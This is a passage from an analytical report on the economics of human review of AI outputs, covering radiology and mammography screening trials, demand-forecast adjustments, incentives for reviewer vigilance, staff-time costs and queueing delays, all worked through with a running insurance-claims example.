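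The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while the clinical history did. So the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, but they couldn't combine it properly with the AI's predictions. Those predictions made them more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors in how the radiologists used the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, which alone would only have limited the benefit. The harm came from treating the predictions as independent of their own reading when both were based on the same image. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect disease and also raises the AI's predicted probability of disease, the prediction adds little new evidence, but the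 radiologist may take it as confirmation and count the shadow twice. The researchers conclude that, unless training can correct these errors, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

Agarwal and colleagues first released these results in 2023, using an AI from 2019. A current AI would presumably outperform more than 78% of radiologists. Its predictions would still be based on the same X-rays the radiologists see, so the double counting may persist.

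The order in which a doctor and an AI give their opinions might affect how well those opinions are combined. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with theirs. One group consulted the AI from the start, while the other wrote down an assessment first, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise. Graders who didn't know the source of each answer marked it out of 19 for the diagnosis, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

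Physicians scored 75% without the AI, 82% with it as a second opinion and 85% with it as a first opinion. The 3-point gap between second and first opinion could be due to chance, but the first-opinion group scored significantly higher, by about 9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. The AI by itself scored 87% according to the trial's results section and 90% according to its abstract. Neither figure differs significantly from the physicians' scores with the AI, but the AI's score comes from only 30 answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

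This is a good result for a hospital that will always have a physician decide, but it is no evidence that the physicians added anything to the AI. Everett and colleagues also found that when physicians revised their work after the second opinion, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, so nearly one in five of the scores that changed went down.

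The AI's second opinion may not have been fully independent either. The researchers told the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but judging by the transcripts, it apparently did not always do so. An AI that has read the reviewer's answer may repeat the reviewer's mistakes, so the two disagree less often and have fewer chances to correct errors.

### Changing demand forecasts

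Companies have let staff change computer predictions for much longer in demand forecasting, where software estimates how much of each product will sell and planners adjust the estimate. They measure the benefit as forecast value added, which is the improvement in accuracy from the adjustment. Suppose the software predicts sales of 100 units, a planner raises this to 130, and the shop sells 105. The error grows from 5 units to 25, so the adjustment has a value added of −20. This measure replaces the count of caught and spoiled answers because forecast errors vary in size. It compares the planner's figure only with the software's, so it doesn't measure how well planners would forecast alone.

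Human adjustments to forecasts have a mixed record at best. The University of Bath's *Improving Accuracy in Demand Forecasting* describes an early analysis of 70,000 company sales forecasts, in which adjustments often wasted managers' time, reduced accuracy and introduced bias. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) later pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the products.

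Whether reviewers raised or lowered a forecast made a large difference to its accuracy. Fildes and colleagues found that upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, while downward ones usually improved it, especially when they were large. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) found the same pattern in 30 million daily AI forecasts for individual products and shops at a large European retailer in 2019. On average, the planners' adjustments did not improve accuracy. Planners made large increases more often than large cuts, but the increases were often inaccurate and the cuts were generally more accurate.

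Optimism probably explains part of this. Fildes and Goodwin list it among the reasons planners change forecasts. A planner who hopes for good sales needs little evidence to raise a forecast. Cutting one sharply goes against that hope, so the planner is more likely to have a concrete reason, such as the end of a promotion. The claim that sharp cuts are better founded is a guess, and Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. More often, planners seemed to react to irrelevant cues.

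Managers may react more strongly to forecast errors when the forecasts come from AI. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, which covers two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer, reports this pattern and finds that managers make larger adjustments when the AI performs poorly. If last week's error was due to chance, a large correction this week will add another error.

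*Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) reports a retail field experiment in which people's adjustments improved the AI's forecasts most when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low. Adjustments helped least when the forecast was short-range and uncertainty was high. This contradicts the common idea that people are most useful when conditions are unpredictable, and may be because planners react to noise in volatile weeks.

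A company can also use software to correct the planners' adjustments. These tend to err in one direction, so the software can estimate the usual bias and remove it from the adjusted forecast. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure of this kind improved accuracy.

The strongest result in favour of human changes is a gain in profit rather than accuracy. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where merchants could override the forecasts used by the stock-ordering software. Profits were 4.92% higher on average than with no human intervention. The same data confirmed that more accurate forecasts do not necessarily bring higher profits. A merchant who orders too many of a high-margin part makes the forecast less accurate but may lose less money than one who runs out. For a business like this, an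 error measure that counts all errors equally would undervalue what its staff contribute.

### Why reviewers miss errors and change right answers

Reviewers who trust an AI check its work less closely. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. Those with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. Participants in the fact-checking experiment also made less effort when the AI was confident, but this did little damage, so the harm from reduced effort varies between tasks.

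Over-reliance lowers the catch rate, but discouraging it can raise the false override rate. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations, and offered some of them better-paid work based on an evaluator's report. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when evaluators saw only their accuracy, and in 26.2% when evaluators also saw how often they had switched. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement, even though they knew evaluators were told to judge only accuracy.

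Workers had reason to fear being judged for relying on AI. Almog later had workers rate one another, with each rater's pay depending on the accuracy of the person they were matched with. Raters still penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more harshly than one wrong answer. If an insurer publishes how often each reviewer disagrees with the AI, to expose those who approve everything, reviewers could therefore disagree more often and become less accurate.

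Reviewers also get little reward for looking when errors are rare. In the claims office, a reviewer meets an error about every 50 minutes if the AI errs in 6% of claims, but only about every five hours if it errs in 1%. At a 50% catch rate, the reviewer would then catch one error every ten hours. Someone who stopped reading the files could therefore go a whole working day without letting through an error that a careful colleague would have caught.

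### What it costs to keep reviewers vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in their 2025 paper *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* that careful human review becomes more expensive to motivate as the AI improves. An employer who can see results but not effort has to pay for results, and when the AI is nearly always right, a lazy reviewer gets nearly the same results as a careful one. The employer must therefore pay more to make care worthwhile. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation may rationally respond by delaying the adoption of a better AI, dropping human oversight and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps staff alert.

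Suppose a claims reviewer catches half of the AI's errors with a careful check and none without one, and needs at least €0.10 a claim to make the effort worthwhile. The insurer pays a bonus for every claim that ends up right. A careful check raises the chance of earning the bonus by half the AI's error rate. At a 6% error rate that is 3 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €0.10 ÷ 0.03 = €3.33. The minimum rises to €6.67 at a 3% error rate and €20 at 1%, and the insurer pays it on almost every claim. Yet if each error costs €200, an AI with a 1% error rate would cost the insurer only €2 a claim in errors without review.

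*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this problem is general. With a fixed bonus per right answer, the necessary pay grows in proportion to 1/q. Checking only a random sample of answers, or paying reviewers for agreeing with one another, doesn't solve the problem. More elaborate pay schemes might slow the growth, but under any scheme that depends only on observed accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

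The proof assumes that pay for a task can't fall below zero. In theory, an employer could avoid the problem by fining reviewers heavily for each missed error, but it might then have trouble finding reviewers. The model also leaves out professional pride. A radiologist who cares about patients has reasons to look closely besides a bonus, so the result applies more to piecework than to medicine. But even a conscientious person has limited attention, and other duties compete for it.

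Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI outputs in a small share of cases where it knows the right answer, and pay reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The reward for careful checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants instead of how many the AI makes. If the insurer plants errors in 5% of claims, careful checking raises the chance of a bonus by 2.5 percentage points, so €4 for each planted error caught is enough. The bonuses average 10 cents a claim, however good the AI becomes, and reviewers also spend time on the planted cases. Reviewers must not be able to recognise those cases without checking them, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

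The scheme has had little testing on people. Yin and colleagues tried it on survey and protein data, using an assumed formula for how workers respond to pay. They also assumed that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one. That assumption matters here because a bonus for catching errors, with no penalty for needless changes, encourages reviewers to change more answers. In the claims office where the AI has a 3% error rate, review stops reducing errors once the false override rate rises from 1.06% to about 1.55%. The insurer would also need to reward reviewers for leaving right answers alone.

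Based on Bastani and Cachon's research, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative suggests a different remedy, which is to use an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Suppose the insurer's AI, which has a 3% error rate overall, is weak at handwritten receipts. Of every 1,000 claims, 200 include such receipts, and the AI gets 24 of those wrong (12%) but only 6 of the other 800. If reviewers check just the 200, they catch 12 errors and spoil about 2 right answers, leaving about 10 fewer errors for 10 hours of work. Checking the other 800 would take 40 more hours and add about 5 errors overall. Keeping reviewers vigilant also costs less, because at a 12% error rate the bonus for a right answer need only be €1.67.

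This works only if the AI's mistakes cluster in cases that a reviewer can recognise. The same Wharton summary describes modern AI tools as failing rarely but unpredictably, and an AI's developers are likely to fix an obvious weakness first. An insurer can check for clusters by sorting a sample of known errors by type of claim. If handwritten receipts account for most of them, it can assign its reviewers to those claims. If the errors are scattered evenly, reviewers have to check everything, which removes a net 0.09 errors an hour when the AI's error rate is 3%.

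## Staff time: case reviews, second opinions and audits

So far, the claims office has paid €3 a claim for review, or three minutes of a reviewer's time at €60 an hour. A real insurer would also pay for the extra work when a reviewer disagrees with the AI, for checks on the reviewers, and for the people who train and manage them. Each of these costs is small, but when an error cost €200, the three-minute check saved only €1 a claim after paying for the reviewer's time, so small added costs can make it lose money.

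### The cost of one reviewed claim

A check takes the least time when the reviewer agrees with the AI, because changing an answer means working out the right one and redoing the decision. In the claims office example, whose figures are all invented, reviewers change 40 of every 1,000 claims, correcting 30 errors and making 10 right answers wrong. Each change takes another 5 minutes. The insurer sends half of the changed claims to a second reviewer, who spends 5 minutes on each. The two reviewers disagree on a quarter of these claims and each spend another 10 minutes resolving the disagreement. Recording the reason for a decision takes 12 seconds per claim. Auditors decide 2% of claims again from scratch, spending 10 minutes on each.

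| Item | Share of claims | Staff minutes each time | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking | 100% | 3 | €3.00 |
| Correcting | 4% | 5 | €0.20 |
| Second opinion | 2% | 5 | €0.10 |
| Settling disagreements | 0.5% | 20 | €0.10 |
| Recording the decision | 100% | 0.2 | €0.20 |
| Audit | 2% | 10 | €0.20 |
| Total | | | €3.80 |

Review still produces a net gain, but the gain has shrunk from €1 a claim to 20 cents. All six costs grow with the number of claims, but others barely depend on it, such as designing the training, building test cases, buying software to log decisions and employing someone to run the review team. Suppose these fixed costs come to €50,000 a year. For an insurer with 50,000 claims a year, they add €1 a claim, so review loses 80 cents a claim. With 500,000 claims, they add only 10 cents, and review gains 10 cents. The break-even volume is 250,000 claims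 a year, so two insurers with the same AI and equally good reviewers could rightly make opposite decisions about review.

Some costs fall between fixed and variable. If one supervisor can manage ten reviewers, hiring an eleventh means hiring a second supervisor too. Refresher courses cost more as the team grows, but not when each reviewer handles more claims.

The insurer should count only the costs that review adds. If it would audit 2% of claims even when the AI decided alone, it should leave out the 20 cents for audits. Choices like this can change the result, so Ferrario and colleagues recommend that organisations report which kinds of cost they counted and how they estimated each one.

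### From minutes to money

An organisation can calculate the cost of review time by dividing the full yearly cost of employing a reviewer by the hours that person is available to review. Suppose a claims reviewer earns €52,000 a year for 1,950 paid hours, or about €27 an hour. Employer contributions add €15,000, and office space and equipment add €11,000, which brings the yearly cost to €78,000. Holidays, sickness, meetings, training and breaks take up 650 of the paid hours, leaving 1,300 for review. Each of those hours costs €78,000 ÷ 1,300 = €60 (€1 a minute), more than twice the hourly wage. This rate already includes the hours reviewers spend in training, so an insurer that uses it should not count them as a separate item.

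Even careful estimates of the cost of one reading in breast screening can differ more than tenfold. For a model of Swedish screening, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, put a radiologist's time at €79 an hour and the reading rate at 29 women an hour, or €2.70 a reading. They also tested a price of €4.80 for readings by an outside company. In a model of the UK programme, Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, used £25.11 a reading, about €29 at 2023 exchange rates.

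Pay cannot explain the gap. Hill and Roadevin started from average salaries of £113,962 for radiologists and £45,600 for radiographers. Over 1,600 working hours, the radiologist's salary comes to about £71 an hour, so £25.11 would pay for about 21 minutes. But in a test described in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, radiologists took about two and a half minutes to read a mammogram, with or without AI. Hill and Roadevin's figure includes temporary staff and the third reading that settles disagreements, and they adjusted it for workload, so it probably covers many hours in which nobody is reading mammograms. The Swedish figure may leave out too many of those hours. The true cost of a reading is probably between the two, and the value of a second radiologist depends heavily on where in that range it falls.

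### Official estimates of oversight cost

In 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission estimated that an organisation using such a system would spend about €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for oversight. At €60 an hour, this pays for 83 to 133 hours, enough to check about 1,700 to 2,700 insurance claims for three minutes each. At the same pace and hourly rate, an insurer that checks 50,000 claims a year would need 2,500 hours of staff time, costing €150,000.

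The Commission's estimate covers the time people spend on oversight but not the cost to those waiting for a decision. It is also a yearly sum that does not rise with the caseload. It could be about right for an organisation that uses its system occasionally or supervises it in general terms, but it is far too low for one that checks thousands of outputs.

Hill and Roadevin use an estimate, based on pilots in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), of £3.89 a mammogram for computing infrastructure, governance, and the staff time spent introducing and overseeing the AI. This is nearly twice the AI's licence fee of £2.02, so a hospital that budgeted only for the licence would leave out about two-thirds of the cost of running the AI. The estimate excludes the cost of reading the mammograms, which Hill and Roadevin calculate separately.

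### How long checking takes

Checking is quick when the reviewer can see what the AI based its answer on. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) timed three doctors and a medical student copying facts from hospital records into a research database. The facts included smoking history and type of bowel disease, and a typical patient had about 280 notes. Each person handled ten patients by hand and ten by checking and correcting an AI's answers. The median time per patient was 9.4 minutes by hand and 3.6 minutes with the AI.

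Accuracy rose from 68% by hand to 89% with the AI, so the doctors did not get faster by letting more errors through. In a separate test on a somewhat different set of facts, the AI alone was right 69% of the time. If the figures are roughly comparable, a check of less than four minutes removed about two-thirds of the AI's errors. That is a very good use of staff time, but the result comes from only four people, and Neuse and colleagues left out patients with unusually long or short records.

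The result is probably due in large part to the software, which showed the passage the AI had relied on beside each answer and opened the full note with one click. This helps a reviewer spot a misreading quickly. But someone who reads only the quoted passages could miss a fact that the AI overlooked in another note.

Reviews may take longer when reviewers give an independent opinion before seeing the AI's. In the trial of AI-assisted diagnosis by Everett and colleagues, physicians who consulted the AI from the start averaged 631 seconds a case, and those who first wrote down their own assessment averaged 688. The 57-second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In an analysis chosen after the trial, the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, and the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. If the 57-second difference is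 real, it adds about €1.25 to each case at €79 an hour. Both groups used the AI, so the comparison does not show whether using the AI saved time.

Checking AI work on long professional tasks can take hours. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tested AI systems on work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. On a set of 220 tasks, experts estimated that doing the work took them 404 minutes on average, at a cost of $361. Experts who graded the results needed 109 minutes on average the first time they saw a task, more than a quarter of the time needed to do it, at a cost of $86.

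The 109 minutes are only a rough guide to how long a real check takes. The graders ranked two or more pieces of work for each task, which presumably took longer than judging one. But they did not have to fix anything, and a manager who signs off a legal brief may read it more carefully than a grader who only has to say which brief is better. The experts reported the 404 minutes themselves, although other experts in the same occupations checked their reports.

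### The limit that review puts on speed

If a person reviews every output, the work cannot take less time than the review. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore

time to do the task without AI ÷ time to review the AI's output

For the GDPval tasks, the speed-up is limited to 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7 times, even if the AI works instantly and never makes a mistake. For the hospital records, the limit is 9.4 ÷ 3.6, or 2.6 times. Lijo compares the rule to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a job that cannot be made faster limits the speed-up of the whole job. He also includes the time spent instructing the AI and waiting for its answer, so the real limit is a little lower.

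The limit is easy to overlook in claims about AI's speed. As Lijo notes, OpenAI announced that leading models could do the GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts. This counts only the time the AI takes. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the time for an expert who asks the AI for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is not good enough:

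expected time = AI time + review time + (share of drafts rejected × time to do the task by hand)

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, needed about 4.5 minutes a task, and graders rated its work better than the human expert's 39% of the time. Reviewing a draft takes the expert 109 minutes, and doing the task without AI takes 404. If the expert rejects and redoes the other 61% of drafts, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. The expert has to accept about 28% of drafts to recover the time spent reviewing them, so with the older GPT-4o, whose drafts were rated better only 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been faster without AI.

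The next table extends the calculation to better models, assuming they are as fast as GPT-5. The last column divides the $86 cost of a review by the share of drafts that the expert rejects.

| Share of drafts accepted | Minutes per task | Speed-up | Review cost per rejected draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 | 0.87 | $98 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 | 1.12 | $141 |
| 80% | 194 | 2.1 | $430 |
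| 95% | 134 | 3.0 | $1,720 |
| 100% | 114 | 3.6 | no rejected drafts |

As the AI improves, the expert spends less time redoing its work, so review takes up a larger share of the expert's time. At a 95% acceptance rate, the expert spends 109 of every 134 minutes on review, which costs $1,720 for each bad draft found. That is probably too much for a routine slide deck, but it may be cheap for work in which a mistake could ruin a client. Experts judged that roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures would have been catastrophic if someone had used the output.

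The calculation understates the benefit of using AI because it assumes that an expert starts again whenever a draft loses. Graders most often judged GPT-5's losing drafts acceptable but not as good as the human version, so an expert could often have repaired the draft instead. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that they left out the time spent reviewing human work, which many workplaces do anyway. If a partner at a law firm already reads every brief, reading the AI's version instead would not add 109 minutes.

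Once most drafts are good, a company can save much more time only by making review faster or by reviewing fewer outputs. One way to make review faster is to link each answer to its source, as Neuse and colleagues did. In the claims office, where an unaided decision takes 10 minutes, shortening the check from three minutes to one raises the maximum speedup from 3.3 times to 10 times.

### Double reading of mammograms

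Breast screening offers the best evidence on how much staff time second opinions take, because in programmes that use double reading, two radiologists read every case. If necessary, they or their colleagues then confer to decide whether to call the woman back. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer.

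Almost all the cost of this second opinion comes from the second reading. At the Swedish prices, a reading costs €2.70 and a conference €5.40, but only 3.9% of examinations go to a conference, so settling disagreements adds €0.21 per woman. That share of the cost would be larger in an organisation that had more frequent disagreements or used more expensive people to settle them.

The Swedish trial described earlier is called MASAI, for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, and only examinations with its highest risk score got a second reading. The trial therefore tested replacing a human check with AI rather than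 adding human review to an AI.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the readings saved. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues added the cancers diagnosed between screenings. The table gives results per 1,000 women, with costs based on Lyth and colleagues' prices.

| Per 1,000 women | Double reading | AI-supported screening |
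|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 2,075 | 1,155 |
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women called back | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Cost of readings | €5,600 | €3,120 |
| AI licence | €0 | €1,900 |
| Cost of calling women back | €7,200 | €7,760 |
| Total of these costs | €12,800 | €12,780 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the trial's AI group, close to the maximum reduction of about 52% possible if one radiologist still has to read every mammogram. This saved almost no money, because the licence cost about three-quarters of the value of the saved readings and recalling slightly more women cost nearly all the rest. The difference in recalls could be due to chance, but at these prices one extra recall costs as much as 137 readings, so a second reader who prevented even a few needless recalls could pay for a lot of reading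 time.

Dropping most second readings did not lead to more missed cancers. A likely reason is that the AI gives most tumours its highest score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past mammograms, found that the version used in MASAI gave that score to 87% of cancers found at screening. The system's makers designed it to give the highest score to about a tenth of examinations. The other nine-tenths would then contain only 13% of these cancers, and an examination given a second reading there would be about 60 times less likely to contain one than an examination in the highest-scoring tenth.

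### The second reader under the net-gain rule

In applying the net-gain rule to MASAI, we treat the second human reading as the review that a programme might keep, and cancers diagnosed between screenings as the errors. Per 1,000 women, full double reading took 920 more readings than AI-supported screening, or about 32 more hours at 29 readings an hour, and 0.21 more of these cancers occurred. The gross gain from keeping the second reader is therefore negative, so no value of λ above zero can justify the extra hours.

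The trial cannot rule out a small benefit from the second reader. The best estimate is that the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. If the rate were 18% higher, double reading would avoid 0.32 of these late diagnoses per 1,000 women, or one for every 100 hours of radiologists' time. At €79 an hour, each late diagnosis avoided would cost €7,900, which many health services would pay if they could find enough radiologists.

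The measured benefit also depends on which errors are counted. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening than the double-reading group, but only about 11 fewer found between screenings. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so most of the other 65 were probably tumours that doctors would otherwise have found later or that would never have caused illness. Finding a tumour early can save a life, but treating a harmless one harms the patient. Hernström and colleagues found that 53 of the additional cancers were invasive, mainly small and not yet spread to the lymph nodes, and 23 were not invasive, about half of them high-grade. This is encouraging, but only longer follow-up can show how many of the women benefited.

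Lyth and colleagues estimated the effects of AI over a lifetime of screening before MASAI's final results were available. In their model, AI saves €59 per woman and adds 10.8 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per 1,000 women. They assumed that two radiologists would read 30% of examinations, as at Linköping University Hospital. The saved readings were worth €20,703 per 1,000 women, slightly less than the €20,840 cost of the AI licence. The whole saving therefore comes from cheaper cancer treatment, because the model assumes that every additional cancer found at screening would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. On that assumption, AI roughly halves the number of cancers between screenings. MASAI later found a 12% reduction that could be due to chance, so the model probably overstates the benefit by a wide margin.

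The model also leaves out the cost of introducing and overseeing the AI. If Swedish hospitals paid as much for this as the NHS pilots did, about €4.50 a mammogram, AI-supported screening would cost more than double reading, because a second radiologist costs only €2.70 a reading. In the UK, where a radiologist costs £25.11 a reading, the AI costs less than a quarter as much, even with oversight included.

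### What the remaining radiologist adds

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, tested an AI alone, which MASAI did not. Two radiologists and the AI read the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The AI alone found 2% fewer, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Adding one radiologist to the AI therefore raised the number of cancers found by about 6%.

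Hill and Roadevin used these results to estimate lifetime costs and health in the UK programme. Compared with double reading, one radiologist with the AI saved £31 per woman and added 0.00019 QALYs, while the AI alone saved £160 and added 0.00009. Adding the radiologist to the AI therefore costs about £128 per woman and gains 0.0001 QALYs. That is roughly £1.3 million per QALY, far above NICE's upper limit of £35,000. Hill and Roadevin conclude that replacing both radiologists with the AI would be most cost-effective.

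Adding the AI to two radiologists was also poor value, at £317,423 per QALY. *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, a modelling study from February 2026, similarly found that AI raised the cost of screening, at $303,279 per QALY gained. In Hill and Roadevin's model, AI is good value when it takes over a reading but poor value when it adds one.

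The result for the last radiologist is uncertain, partly because Hill and Roadevin's high price for a reading accounts for much of the £128. Even if the whole £128 fell by 90%, in line with the Swedish price, the radiologist would still cost about £128,000 per QALY. The health effect of using the AI alone is also very uncertain (95% interval: a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094). If the loss were 0.00077 QALYs, the radiologist would add almost ten times as much health as the best estimate suggests, at about £134,000 per QALY with the UK price of a reading or £13,000 with the Swedish one. On these figures, a health service should pay for the last radiologist only if readings are as cheap as in the Swedish model and the AI alone is much worse for women's health than the best estimate suggests.

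The same comparison may look different to the public when it is expressed in deaths. Among 100,000 women, the model predicts 1,506 deaths from breast cancer with one radiologist and the AI, and 1,535 with the AI alone. The radiologist's work would prevent 29 deaths at a cost of about £12.8 million, or roughly £440,000 per death prevented.

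## Throughput: the delay that review causes for other cases

A claim that needs three minutes of checking can wait an hour for a reviewer. The staff costs calculated so far don't include that wait or the harm to the person waiting for the money. The wait depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. When they are busy, making each check a quarter longer can nearly quadruple the average wait.

### Why waits grow near full capacity

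Utilisation is the share of reviewers' available time that they spend on cases. A reviewer who receives 3.5 cases an hour and spends 12 minutes on each works 42 minutes of every hour, a utilisation of 70%.

If cases arrived at even intervals and each took exactly 12 minutes, none would wait. Real cases arrive in clumps, and some take far longer than others. Suppose that cases arrive at random and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are shorter than average and a few are much longer. Then

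average wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × average checking time

At 70% utilisation, the average wait before the reviewer starts on a case is 0.7 ÷ 0.3 × 12 = 28 minutes. If checks take 15 minutes instead of 12, utilisation rises to 87.5% and the wait increases by 77 minutes, to 0.875 ÷ 0.125 × 15 = 105 minutes. If only 2 cases arrive each hour, the same change raises the wait from 8 minutes to 15.

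The difference arises because a backlog clears only in the reviewer's spare time. With 3.5 cases an hour, the reviewer has 18 spare minutes an hour if checks take 12 minutes, but only 7.5 if they take 15. With the longer checks, the queue takes much longer to clear after a burst of arrivals, and another burst may come before it has cleared. At 100% utilisation the reviewer never catches up, and the average wait grows without limit.

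Waits are much shorter when reviewers share a queue. If two reviewers each take 15 minutes a case and have separate queues of 3.5 cases an hour, the average wait is 105 minutes. Sharing one queue of 7 cases an hour cuts the average wait to 49 minutes, because neither reviewer sits idle while a case waits for the other.

### Rework and uneven checking times

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait for one reviewer whatever the pattern of checking times, as long as cases arrive at random. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply it to work that people do with AI. In slightly different notation, it is

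average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × m

Here ρ is utilisation, m is the average time a case takes, and v measures how uneven those times are (their variance divided by the square of their average). For exponential times v is 1, which gives the simpler formula above. If every check took exactly 15 minutes, v would be 0 and the 105-minute wait would halve. If v were 3, the wait would double to 210 minutes, although the reviewer would do no more work.

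Long cases cause delays because other cases must wait while a reviewer works on them. If 3.5 cases arrive an hour, about ten more will be waiting when the reviewer finishes a three-hour case.

AI can make handling times more uneven while shortening the average. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, an AI drafts an answer and a person checks it for half an hour. After that, 85% of drafts need no further work. In the other 15%, the person misses an error, which comes back to the same team as a complaint or correction and takes another 2 hours 20 minutes on average. Including this rework, a task takes an average of 0.85 hours with AI, compared with 1 hour by hand, but v rises from 0.10 by hand to 1.25 with AI.

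At 0.5 tasks an hour, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, it gives about 5 hours by hand and 3 hours with AI. The two waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour. Above that rate, people working by hand are so close to capacity that the time AI saves matters more than the unevenness it adds.

These results come from a model with chosen inputs, not from measurements of a real office. The wait also excludes the time that people spend on the task itself. With that time included, the same formulas show that the total time from arrival to completion is no more than about a minute longer with AI than by hand, and is shorter at most arrival rates. The example proves that faster work can lengthen a queue, but the effect on customers here is small.

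In the model, AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if checking plus expected rework takes less time than doing the task by hand, and if enough tasks go through the AI. If 1.1 tasks arrive each hour and each takes an hour by hand, the team falls steadily behind unless it sends at least 61% of them through the AI. Above about 1.18 tasks an hour, it would fall behind even if it sent all of them.

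Avoiding rework can also be a reason to keep review. In the claims office, the three-minute check prevents one error for every 150 minutes of checking. If each error that gets through takes the same team more than 150 minutes to fix, checking reduces the team's total workload. An insurer whose complaints go to another department could easily miss this, because its claims team would see only the time spent checking.

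### The congestion price

The congestion price is the cost that one more minute of reviewer time imposes on waiting cases. For one reviewer with random arrivals and exponential checking times, lengthening every check slightly makes other cases wait ρ/(1 − ρ)² minutes longer for each minute added. The price is this extra wait multiplied by the cost of a minute's wait. The table assumes that checks take 15 minutes on average and that each minute a claim waits costs 2 cents.

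| Utilisation | Average wait | Waiting caused per added minute of checking | Congestion price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | €0.04 |
| 70% | 35 minutes | 7.8 minutes | €0.16 |
| 87.5% | 105 minutes | 56 minutes | €1.12 |
| 95% | 285 minutes | 380 minutes | €7.60 |

The insurer pays €1 for a minute of a reviewer's time. It can ignore the delay that this minute causes for other cases at 50% utilisation, but at 95% the delay costs more than €7.

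A higher congestion price also raises the error risk at which a draft is worth checking. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer can tell from a quick look roughly how likely a draft is to be wrong, and that checking removes the remaining risk at a steady rate, κ (kappa). The reviewer should then check a draft only if its error risk exceeds

cost of a minute of reviewer time ÷ (κ × cost of an escaped error)

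Suppose an escaped error costs €200 and checking removes risk at a rate of 25% a minute. The first moments of a check are worth €50 a minute multiplied by the draft's error risk. At 50% utilisation, a minute of reviewer time costs €1.04 in pay and delay, so drafts with an error risk above 2.1% are worth checking. At 95% utilisation it costs €8.60, and the cut-off is 17%. (Bartolucci and Vivo count only the delay, which gives slightly lower cut-offs.)

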